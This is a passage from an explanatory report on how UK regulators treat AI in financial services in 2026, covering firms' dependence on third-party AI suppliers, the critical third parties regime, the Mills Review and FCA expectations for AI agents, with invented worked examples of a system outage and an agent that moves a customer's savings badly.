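Firms reported many more systems in 2026, and the number of high-materiality ones rose despite the fall in the last row. The third-party share of these high-materiality systems also rose, from 35% to 53%, so the number that firms bought in must have grown by more than half.

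Only 24% of responding firms reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, compared with 77% for AI they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Today 40% see their dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expect it to be one within three years.

The 2024 survey gave similar results. A third of AI uses came from third parties, up from 17% in 2022, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% claimed a complete understanding. FIN.'s *BoE and FCA report on AI in financial services* attributes the partial understanding mainly to third-party models. The two editions worded the question about understanding differently, so they can't show whether firms' understanding has improved or worsened.

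Only about 100 firms completed the 2026 survey, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in the *Financial Times*. Ten firms accounted for 43% of the systems reported. The percentages of systems therefore mostly describe large users of AI, while a small broker may buy all its AI from suppliers.

### How dependence arises

Suppose a bank buys software that checks suspicious payments. The software company rents the language model inside it from an AI developer, which runs the model on a cloud company's computers. The bank has a contract only with the software company. If the cloud service fails, the bank may spend the first hour finding out which company is at fault.

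Each layer adds a chance of failure. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. A chain of three such services, each needing the next and failing independently, is down for about 26 hours a year. A second software company would help less than the bank expects if it rents the same model or uses the same cloud as the first.

Firms also depend on AI developers in a less obvious way, through model updates. A developer may withdraw a model, or change it to make it cheaper or safer, and this can alter how the bank's software treats a borderline payment, even though the bank approved only the old version. In 2024 firms also named "hidden" models, embedded in other products, among the risks they expected to increase most.

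The bank also becomes more dependent on the software as its staff lose the skills to work without it, and no supplier contract will fix that. Staff who used to check payments move to other jobs, and after two years few people remember how to do the work manually.

### Choosing and controlling a supplier

FCA rules already require a bank or investment firm that outsources a critical or important function to keep the expertise to supervise its supplier, have access to the relevant data, and be able to end the arrangement without harming the continuity or quality of its services. Buying an AI tool does not always count as outsourcing under these rules, but a firm that relies on one for an important service would be wise to meet at least the same requirements.

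The bank should test a supplier's system before buying it, when problems are cheapest to find. A supplier's claim of 98% accuracy describes results on the supplier's test data, so the bank should run the system on its own past cases, including the awkward ones. It should also ask which companies supply the model and the cloud, how often the model changes, and what other customers did during the last outage. Some of the answers will be hard to use. The FCA has called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether suppliers' AI fits their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*. In the 2026 survey, 54% of respondents had difficulty applying model risk management principles to suppliers' models, the most commonly reported governance problem.

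A good contract gives the bank test results, prompt notice of incidents, a say over new subcontractors, and help with switching to another supplier. It rarely covers the bank's full loss after a failure. Suppliers commonly cap compensation at a multiple of the annual fee, so a bank that pays £200,000 a year might recover only a small part of a £3 million loss. A broker with six staff will not get Microsoft to rewrite its terms, but it can compare several suppliers' standard terms and avoid using the tool for work its staff could not do by hand.

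Notice of a model change is useful only if it gives a firm enough time to test the new version. If testing takes six weeks and the supplier gives 30 days' notice, the firm will have to go live with a model it has not finished testing. A right to stay on the old version for three months would solve this. If the supplier refuses, the firm could keep a shorter set of tests that takes only a few days, and restrict what the new version may decide until the full tests are done.

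The bank may not hear about every change, so it should also run its test cases on a regular schedule. With only 20 cases, a model that is still right 95% of the time will score 17 or lower about once in every 13 runs, so a score of 17 is weak evidence of a change. With 200 cases, a drop from about 190 right answers to 170 would almost certainly mean that something had changed.

A fallback keeps the service going for hours or days, so the bank also needs an exit plan for losing a supplier permanently. The supplier may go bust, double its prices or withdraw the product. The bank should own copies of its instructions to the model, its test cases and its records, in a form that another supplier could use. It should also compare the time needed to replace the supplier with the supplier's notice period. If finding, testing and installing a replacement takes five months and the notice period is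 three, the fallback has to last two months.

### A two-day outage

A fallback can quickly prove inadequate, as this invented example shows. A bank's software flags 12,000 payments a day for possible fraud or sanctions breaches, and holds each one until the alert is cleared. A supplier's AI system clears all 12,000 alerts, but without it the bank's staff can clear only 3,000 a day. The bank has set its impact tolerance, the most disruption it could tolerate, at 24 hours for any held payment.

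The AI system goes down for two days. The queue grows by 9,000 payments a day, so 18,000 are waiting when the system returns. If alerts arrive evenly around the clock and staff handle the oldest first, the first payment passes the 24-hour limit about 32 hours into the outage.

The disruption continues after the outage ends. The system can clear 12,000 alerts a day, but 12,000 new ones arrive each day, so only the 3,000 that staff clear each day reduce the queue. Staff need six more days to empty it, and the bank has to choose whose alerts wait in the meantime. If staff went back to their normal jobs, the queue would never shrink.

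| Order of work once the system returns | Payments held for more than 24 hours | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| System and staff both take the oldest alerts first | 32,000 | 36 hours |
| System takes new alerts, staff work through the queue | 20,000 | 6 days |

Clearing alerts oldest first delays more customers, but none for very long. Giving new alerts to the system spares 12,000 people a delay of over a day, but leaves some others without their money for most of a week. The shorter maximum wait is probably better if the held payments include wages and rent. The bank exceeds its tolerance either way, and it would do better to make this choice before an outage.

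To stay within 24 hours, the bank would have to clear 6,000 alerts a day by hand, twice what its staff can manage. Or it could halve the number of alerts that staff must review, for instance by releasing small payments to people the customer has paid before. That would release 12,000 payments unchecked over the two days. If one in 200 were fraudulent, 60 frauds would get through, which the bank might reasonably accept. It could not do the same with sanctions alerts, because paying a sanctioned person is illegal.

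Raising the tolerance to three days would let the bank meet it without solving the problem. A tolerance is supposed to reflect how much disruption customers and markets can bear, which doesn't depend on how many staff the bank has.

The bank also needs to test the figure of 3,000, because staff who have not cleared alerts in bulk for a year might manage only 2,000, which would leave 20,000 payments waiting. It could do this by switching the system off for a few hours on a quiet day, with the supplier ready to restore it. A desktop exercise in which managers agree that staff would step in would not reveal the shortfall.

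An outage is obvious, but other failures are harder to notice. Suppose that, after an update, the system keeps working but wrongly releases 1% of the payments it checks. No queue forms, and in two weeks the bank lets through 1,680 payments it should have stopped. The fallback helps only if the bank's monitoring detects the fault and someone has the authority to switch over.

### Why one firm's controls are not enough

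The bank in the example could double its trained staff and still be in trouble if its competitors use the same supplier. Suppose 20 banks each have a 1% chance of losing their system on any given day. If they use separate suppliers whose failures are unrelated, five or more banks will lose their systems on the same day about once in 2,000 years. If they all use one supplier, all 20 will lose their systems together three or four times a year. A bank can't see this difference from its own figures alone, because its own risk is 1% a day in both cases.

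Fallback plans can also conflict when firms use them at the same time. Several banks may have contracts with the same backup supplier, which can serve only two of them, or may call the same agency for temporary staff. A bank whose own systems are working can still be affected if payments its customers expect are delayed elsewhere.

Something similar has already happened with ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including some at banks, airlines and hospitals, many of which had managed their own systems competently.

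Many UK financial firms rely on the same few technology suppliers. In the 2026 survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网. In 2024, the top three accounted for 73% of relationships for cloud, 44% for models and 33% for data. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has warned that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". Shared models could also cause problems without failing. Buzzacott suggests that asset managers ask whether widespread use of the same models could make firms across a market act alike, for instance by selling the same shares at the same time.

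The trade association techUK favours giving firms more choice of suppliers. It published a paper on 25 November on how competition among AI and cloud suppliers could support growth in financial services, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). It argues that the UK can have control without owning the technology. Its members sell technology, so they have an interest in this remedy, but the argument has some merit because a firm that can switch suppliers is less dependent on any one of them. Choice would help less in a sudden outage, since few firms could move an important system in a day, and if many tried, they would probably turn to the same two or three alternatives.

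A regulator can see the whole pattern only if firms report it. The FCA is introducing rules on reporting operational incidents and important third parties under policy statement PS26/2. Forvis Mazars' *FCA new rules for reporting operational incidents and third parties* links them to growing dependence on external providers. The rules cover more than formal outsourcing, according to A-Team Insight, so they should apply to many AI tools. But A-Team Insight warns that many firms keep the information in separate systems of uneven quality. If a bank reports its software company but does not know whose AI model the software uses, the FCA will not learn that either.

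### The critical third parties regime

Parliament has given the Treasury the power to designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then directly oversee the resilience of the services it provides to the sector. Their rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply to a supplier only after designation, and the Treasury designated none for more than a year. CMS reports that this worried the Treasury Committee, which urged the government in January 2026 to designate the AI and cloud providers that finance depends on most.

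The Treasury has since designated four cloud providers: Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK. The regulators were due to begin overseeing them on 13 July 2026, according to Wraight. The list includes no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so the committee has got about half of what it asked for. The regulators may oversee some AI indirectly through the four, because Google and Microsoft also sell models, and other developers rent the computers their models run on.

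Whether to add a model developer depends on how hard its models would be to replace. A developer's failure would cause little disruption if banks could switch to a rival's model within hours, but it could be as serious as losing a cloud provider if their software, instructions and tests were all built around one model. The 2024 figures showed less concentration in models than in cloud services, which supports starting with cloud providers, but AI has changed a lot since then.

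Designation does not certify that a supplier is safe, and firms remain responsible for their own checks and contingency plans. The regulators' strongest sanction is to restrict a critical third party from supplying financial firms, but using it against a large cloud provider could cause the disruption the regime exists to prevent. The regime is probably useful mainly for information and testing, since a regulator can ask Amazon for things that a building society cannot. CMS notes that the UK authorities have also signed an agreement with their European counterparts to share information about these suppliers, which operate internationally.

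### The May 2026 statement on frontier AI and cyber attacks

AI can also cause failures at firms that don't use it. On 15 May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on the cyber risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It applies to all regulated firms and to companies that run financial market infrastructure, according to Cooley's *Busy Week for AI*. The authorities called these models a step-change in capability, Linklaters reports. They said malicious use of the models increases the threats to customers, firms' soundness, market integrity and financial stability, and that they expect these risks to grow, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

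The statement asks firms to be able to protect themselves, detect attacks, contain them and recover. Much of the advice is familiar, such as controlling who has access to systems, securing networks and protecting data. A newer suggestion is that firms consider automated defences, including some that use AI, to keep pace with attackers who use AI. For recovery, the authorities pointed to practices they had published in October 2025, according to RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* (2026). The statement introduced no new requirements, despite the word "rules" in that title. Baker McKenzie advises reading the statement together with the FCA's existing rules on governance, systems and controls, which are binding.

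The FCA followed up with its September review of firms, which mainly found that AI was helping to discover software weaknesses faster than firms could fix them, A&O Shearman reports. As with the payment alerts, finding problems faster increases the backlog if firms can't also fix them faster. A bank that learns of 300 weaknesses a month and can fix 200 will have 1,200 outstanding after a year. Firms told the FCA that human oversight remained critical, and Regulation Tomorrow adds that senior leaders may need a clearer view of how frontier AI affects their dependence on suppliers.

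That dependence makes the repairs harder, because a bank usually can't fix a flaw in a supplier's software itself. It has to wait for the supplier's update and then install it quickly, before attackers exploit the flaw. But the controls on AI suppliers call for time to test each update before it goes live. A bank can do both by asking suppliers to separate security fixes from changes to how a model behaves. It could then install the fixes within a day or two, after a short test and with a way to reverse them, and give the other changes the full six weeks.

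## How do the expectations apply to AI agents?

An AI agent plans and takes actions towards a goal on someone's behalf. If a chatbot recommends a poor savings account, the customer still has to open it herself and may notice the problem before she does. An agent can open the account and move her money before anyone has checked it. According to journalists and lawyers, the October examples mostly concern AI that firms use in their own business. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a statement to firms, technology providers and social media platforms dated 24 November 2026, deals with agents more directly.

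Agents have spread quickly. In March 2026, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the FCA and the UK regulators for competition, data protection and communications, published *The Future of Agentic AI*. The paper described most agents then in use as closely supervised and able to handle only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. By November, firms were moving from experiments to deployment, and the FCA was talking to companies that wanted to offer personal agents to UK consumers.

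### What changes when AI acts

Payment systems are generally designed for a person to approve each payment. With an agent, the customer gives permission in advance, for actions she may not be able to foresee. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, this permission needs to have limits, the customer needs to be able to withdraw it, and a firm needs to be able to verify it without asking her again at every step. Even then, she may forget what she agreed to months earlier.

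An agent that may spend up to £50 at a time without asking could still spend £2,000 in 40 payments, so the customer also needs a cap on total spending. Having the customer approve every payment is safer in principle, but a customer who gets ten requests a day will soon stop reading them. A sensible compromise is to let the agent make small, easily reversed payments without approval, and to require approval for large or irreversible ones.

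Mistakes by AI agents can do more harm because agents act faster than people. A human adviser who misunderstands a product might give bad advice to five customers before a colleague notices, while an agent could act on the same misunderstanding for thousands of people overnight. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that interactions between agents also increase the risks to financial stability. Jessica Rusu of the FCA said in October that reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes.

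Responsibility for an AI agent's action is harder to trace because several companies may have contributed to it. According to Digital Watch's summary of the DRCF's paper, *The future of agentic AI*, the company that provides the model has a role in monitoring and emergency controls, the company that builds a system around the model adapts those controls, and the business that deploys the system oversees it in use. Even with this division, UK regulators will not accept "my agent did it" as a defence from the business.

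### The Mills Review

In January 2026 the FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July, describes shifts in how firms work, how consumers make decisions, how companies compete, and how criminals commit fraud and cyber attacks.

Mills uses a scale of five roles to describe how much people hand over to AI. Each role is named after what the human does.

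| Human's role | What the AI does | Example with savings |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked | Summarises an account's terms |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Works out with her how much she can lock away |
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends one | Suggests an account and leaves the decision to her |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to approve | Fills in the application and waits for her to confirm |
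| Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance | Moves her savings whenever it finds a better rate |

HSF Kramer reports that summarising product terms is one of the Review's own examples. The other savings examples are invented.

Financial firms have so far mostly kept people in the operator and collaborator roles, according to *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields. Freshfields advises firms to classify their uses of AI by the scale, and says this may become a reference point in conversations with supervisors. But the classification is accurate only if people actually perform the role it gives them. For example, a customer who confirms every transfer without reading it is effectively an observer, even if the firm classifies them as an approver.

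Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA:

1. Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that do not, starting with a review of general-purpose AI outside it.
2. Strengthen coordination with other authorities, in the UK and abroad, on risks such as fraud and shared dependence on the same AI suppliers.
3. Monitor the move to more autonomous AI, and clarify how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply to it.
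4. Expand the AI Lab so that the FCA can evaluate models itself, without relying only on what firms and developers report.
5. Lay the foundations for "agentic finance", with a framework for authorising agents, identifying them and holding someone accountable for them.
6. Use AI agents in the FCA's own supervision.
7. Develop a free, public-interest AI service that gives consumers reliable financial information and support.

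The list contains no proposal for AI-specific rules. Mills found that the overall framework "remains sound", according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, and the people he consulted wanted clarity about the existing system more than changes to it. His report only advises the FCA's board, so it did not change any rules.

On 19 October, Rusu said the FCA was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work. EconoTimes does not identify the seventh. A&O Shearman doubted that Mills had made the business case for the free consumer service, which would need public money, but that does not prove this was the recommendation the FCA left out.

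The recommendation on agentic finance matters most for firms that will deal with other people's agents. If a bank cannot tell who would pay for an agent's mistake, it will probably ask the customer to confirm each step, which would remove much of the benefit of delegating. Freshfields reports that Mills favoured building trust through a protocol for firms designing and deploying agents, and through standards for agents within Open Finance, the planned system for sharing customers' financial data with their permission. Rusu said the FCA would work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, but gave no deadline.

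### How willing consumers are to delegate

Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK consumers of retail financial services for the Review in April 2026. According to EconoTimes, one in five would probably or definitely use AI that acts on its own within preset goals or instructions, if it were available to them. International Adviser reports that this is equivalent to 11 million adults.

That number may not predict actual use, because people are poor at judging whether they will use a product they have never seen. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since in a sample this large chance alone would move a result of 20% by only about one percentage point either way. Only 16% of respondents said they used AI to help with their personal finances, mainly to summarise, explain and compare information, so more people expressed interest in an agent than said they used the much simpler existing tools.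 Between a quarter and a third held negative views of AI in financial services.

A&O Shearman reports that 68% worried about misuse of their data, 67% about a lack of protection if something went wrong, and 65% about power becoming concentrated in large firms. Protection was the most common factor in deciding whether to use AI (32%), just ahead of evidence that the AI was accurate and reliable (30%).

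Many people do not know what protection they have. The survey described someone getting advice about investment options from a general-purpose AI tool, and only 40% of respondents correctly said that there was no formal route to recourse. In July the FCA also surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. This second survey was much smaller and its results may not apply to older people, but it covered a group that may be among the first to use agents.

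### The November statement

*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) is the fullest public account of the statement. The FCA expects a regulated firm to understand how much autonomy its AI systems have, what risks they create and what controls they need, both in real time and under stress. Under the Consumer Duty, the firm must also establish how customers authorise transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have given, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

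Firms must also prepare for agents that their customers use. A bank needs to know when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do. It also needs to establish how the customer can get help if the agent goes wrong. The FCA asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent instructs, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so, but it left the answers to them. A bank may lose customers if it refuses all such payments, but it may have trouble telling a customer's agent from a fraudster's if it accepts them all.

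Technology providers may need authorisation whatever they call themselves. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money or arranging borrowing. This is a useful but imperfect rule of thumb, because the FCA's list of activities that may need authorisation includes financial advice and some information services as well as payments and credit broking.

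A product can also move into regulated activity after launch. A budgeting app might begin by explaining financial terms, then gain three updates that let it first read customers' bank accounts, then make payments, and then introduce customers to lenders. Each update may involve a different regulated activity, so the company would have to check its legal position every time it adds a feature. The FCA said it would keep assessing agentic products as they change.

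The same expectations apply to social media platforms that launch agents. These platforms have particular reason to check the rules on financial promotions, which restrict who may invite or persuade people to invest. If a platform already carries advertisements for investments, its agent could promote them too. The FCA also wants AI providers to give clear and consistent disclaimers about the limits of the financial information their models generate, and to support them with operational safeguards.

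In separate guidance for consumers, the FCA describes several ways to control an agent, including approving each transaction and letting it act within preset limits. It encourages people to check what protection they would have if a transaction went wrong, and to think about what personal and financial information they share.

The statement mainly adds to the October examples by covering agents that work for the customer and come from outside the firm, and companies that the FCA does not yet regulate. A bank can test its own chatbot on different groups of customers before launch, as the October page suggests, but it cannot do that with an agent that a customer has just downloaded. On accountability, the statement largely repeats what firms already knew, which is that they and their senior managers stay responsible even for systems that another company built.

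The FCA then moved closer to the format of its October page. On 30 November, O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator had set out "good and poor practice" for firms and called for clear limits on agents to protect consumers. The FCA modified the October page the next day, but it is unclear whether the two are connected. It also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, where firms, technology companies and policymakers will discuss agents, but has not set a date.

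*Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a statement by the DRCF's four regulators on 30 October, explains how existing law applies to personal agents. The regulators wrote to ministers on 16 November, and Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that companies' engagement with them "has not been consistently early or open". He names Meta's Muse as an example of the products they had in mind.

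### An agent moves savings to a worse account

In this invented case, Priya has £30,000 in an easy-access account that pays 4.5% a year. She tells an AI agent to keep her money in the best easy-access account. The agent moves everything to an account advertising 5%, but does not account for the rate falling to 2% after three months, and does not check again. Over a year she earns £825 in simple interest, £525 less than she would have earned at 4.5%.

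For the first three months she is £37.50 ahead, so an early check would show the agent doing well. If it did the same for 10,000 customers with the same savings, they would lose £5.25 million in total, and probably none would complain until the rate fell.

If Priya's bank supplies the agent, the Consumer Duty applies, and the bank would struggle to argue that it could not foresee the end of an introductory rate. If she complains to the bank and disagrees with its reply, she can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman could tell the bank to pay her the lost interest, and if she accepts the decision, the bank is bound by it.

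She would not automatically win. The bank would have a much better defence if she had asked for "the highest rate today", or had confirmed the move after seeing a clear warning about the rate. The outcome would depend on records of what she asked for, what the agent found and what it showed her.

If the agent comes from a general-purpose chatbot company that the FCA has not authorised, the Consumer Duty does not apply, and the ombudsman generally cannot consider a complaint against the company. Priya still has rights under general consumer law, which requires a business to provide a paid service with reasonable care and skill. But she might have to go to court over £525, perhaps against a company based abroad, and prove that it was careless. Her position could be weaker if she used a free version.

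| | Priya's bank supplies the agent | An unauthorised chatbot company supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection | Consumer Duty and general consumer law | General consumer law |
| Accountable individual | A senior manager at the bank | Nobody under FCA rules |
| Complaint | The bank must investigate and reply, usually within eight weeks | The company follows its own process |
| If she disagrees with the reply | Free decision from the ombudsman | Court claim |

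The chatbot company may have needed authorisation to move Priya's money, because making a payment from a customer's account at another company can be a regulated payment service. Recommending a cash savings account is generally not a regulated activity in the UK, unlike recommending shares or a pension. If the company broke the law by moving the money, the FCA could act against it, but Priya still couldn't take her complaint to the ombudsman. She would therefore have less protection than if the company had been authorised.

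The old bank and the new bank may both owe the customer nothing, because the old one followed an instruction and the new one paid the rate it advertised. If she had told the agent only to recommend accounts, she could argue that she never authorised the transfer. Banks normally have to refund unauthorised payments, but her old bank might reply that she gave the agent access to her account. Keeping the original instruction would help a customer argue that the transfer was unauthorised.

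Many real products will fall between these two cases, with a chatbot company providing the conversation and an authorised partner moving the money. Priya may not know which of them made the mistake. The partner might say it carried out a valid payment, while the chatbot company might say it only supplied information. Terms that clearly name one company to handle complaints would help her more than a long explanation of how the two divide the work.

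Agents may also change how people complain. Freshfields notes that AI could help consumers understand their rights and prepare complaints, but also flood firms and the ombudsman with poor ones. Mills considers a future in which a customer's agent complains and a firm's agent resolves the case. This would require reliable records and a way to pass difficult cases to people.

### Should the perimeter cover general-purpose AI?

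UK law lists the activities that require authorisation, whatever technology a company uses to carry them out. The FCA treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, but a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* that Mills, a senior FCA official, thinks the UK should review whether models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulating.

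Consumers' confusion is a strong argument for extending the perimeter. A licensed adviser owes clients a duty of care and carries insurance, as PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) explains, whereas a chatbot can give a similar-sounding answer without either. Yet more than a quarter of UK consumers trust AI for financial advice. Regulated firms also complain of unfair competition, because the rules limit how personal their own suggestions can be. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, supported reconsidering the perimeter, partly so that firms compete on equal terms. PIMFA's members would benefit if their new competitors faced the same costs.

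Extending it could also take away help that people need. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, according to the Review, and £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. An extra percentage point of interest on that money would be worth £3 billion a year. If every answer about savings required authorisation, AI companies might block such questions in the UK, and many of the people affected would get no help. This argument holds only if the answers are good. Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk told International Adviser that "a plausible-sounding chatbot" for everyone would not close the advice gap.

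Drawing the new boundary would also be difficult, because people can use the same model to get recipes, learn about compound interest and discuss whether to transfer a pension. Other laws already cover some of the harm. In March, the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, published guidance for businesses that deploy agents (Lewis Silkin, *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI*, 2026). Mills concluded that the activity-based perimeter was still broadly sound and did not recommend extending it immediately.

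The case for new law looks weaker for agents that move money, because existing rules on payments and credit already cover much of what they do. There is a larger gap in the rules for chatbots that strongly influence a decision but leave the customer to carry it out. Disclaimers would be cheap and might correct some of the mistaken beliefs in the surveys, but they would not give Priya anyone to complain to. Mills also suggested that the FCA consider asking for stronger powers under the Designated Activities Regime, which allows rules for a particular activity without requiring full authorisation. That could suit chatbots better than treating their makers as financial advisers.

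The FCA can clarify its guidance on where the perimeter lies, but the government and Parliament would have to change the law to extend it. Mills recommended that the FCA launch its review of general-purpose AI within three to six months, between 6 October 2026 and 6 January 2027. A&O Shearman treated this as a commitment by the FCA, while Freshfields called it a potential review. By early December the FCA did not appear to have announced a start date or terms of reference, although the November statement and the request for disclaimers address some of the same issues.
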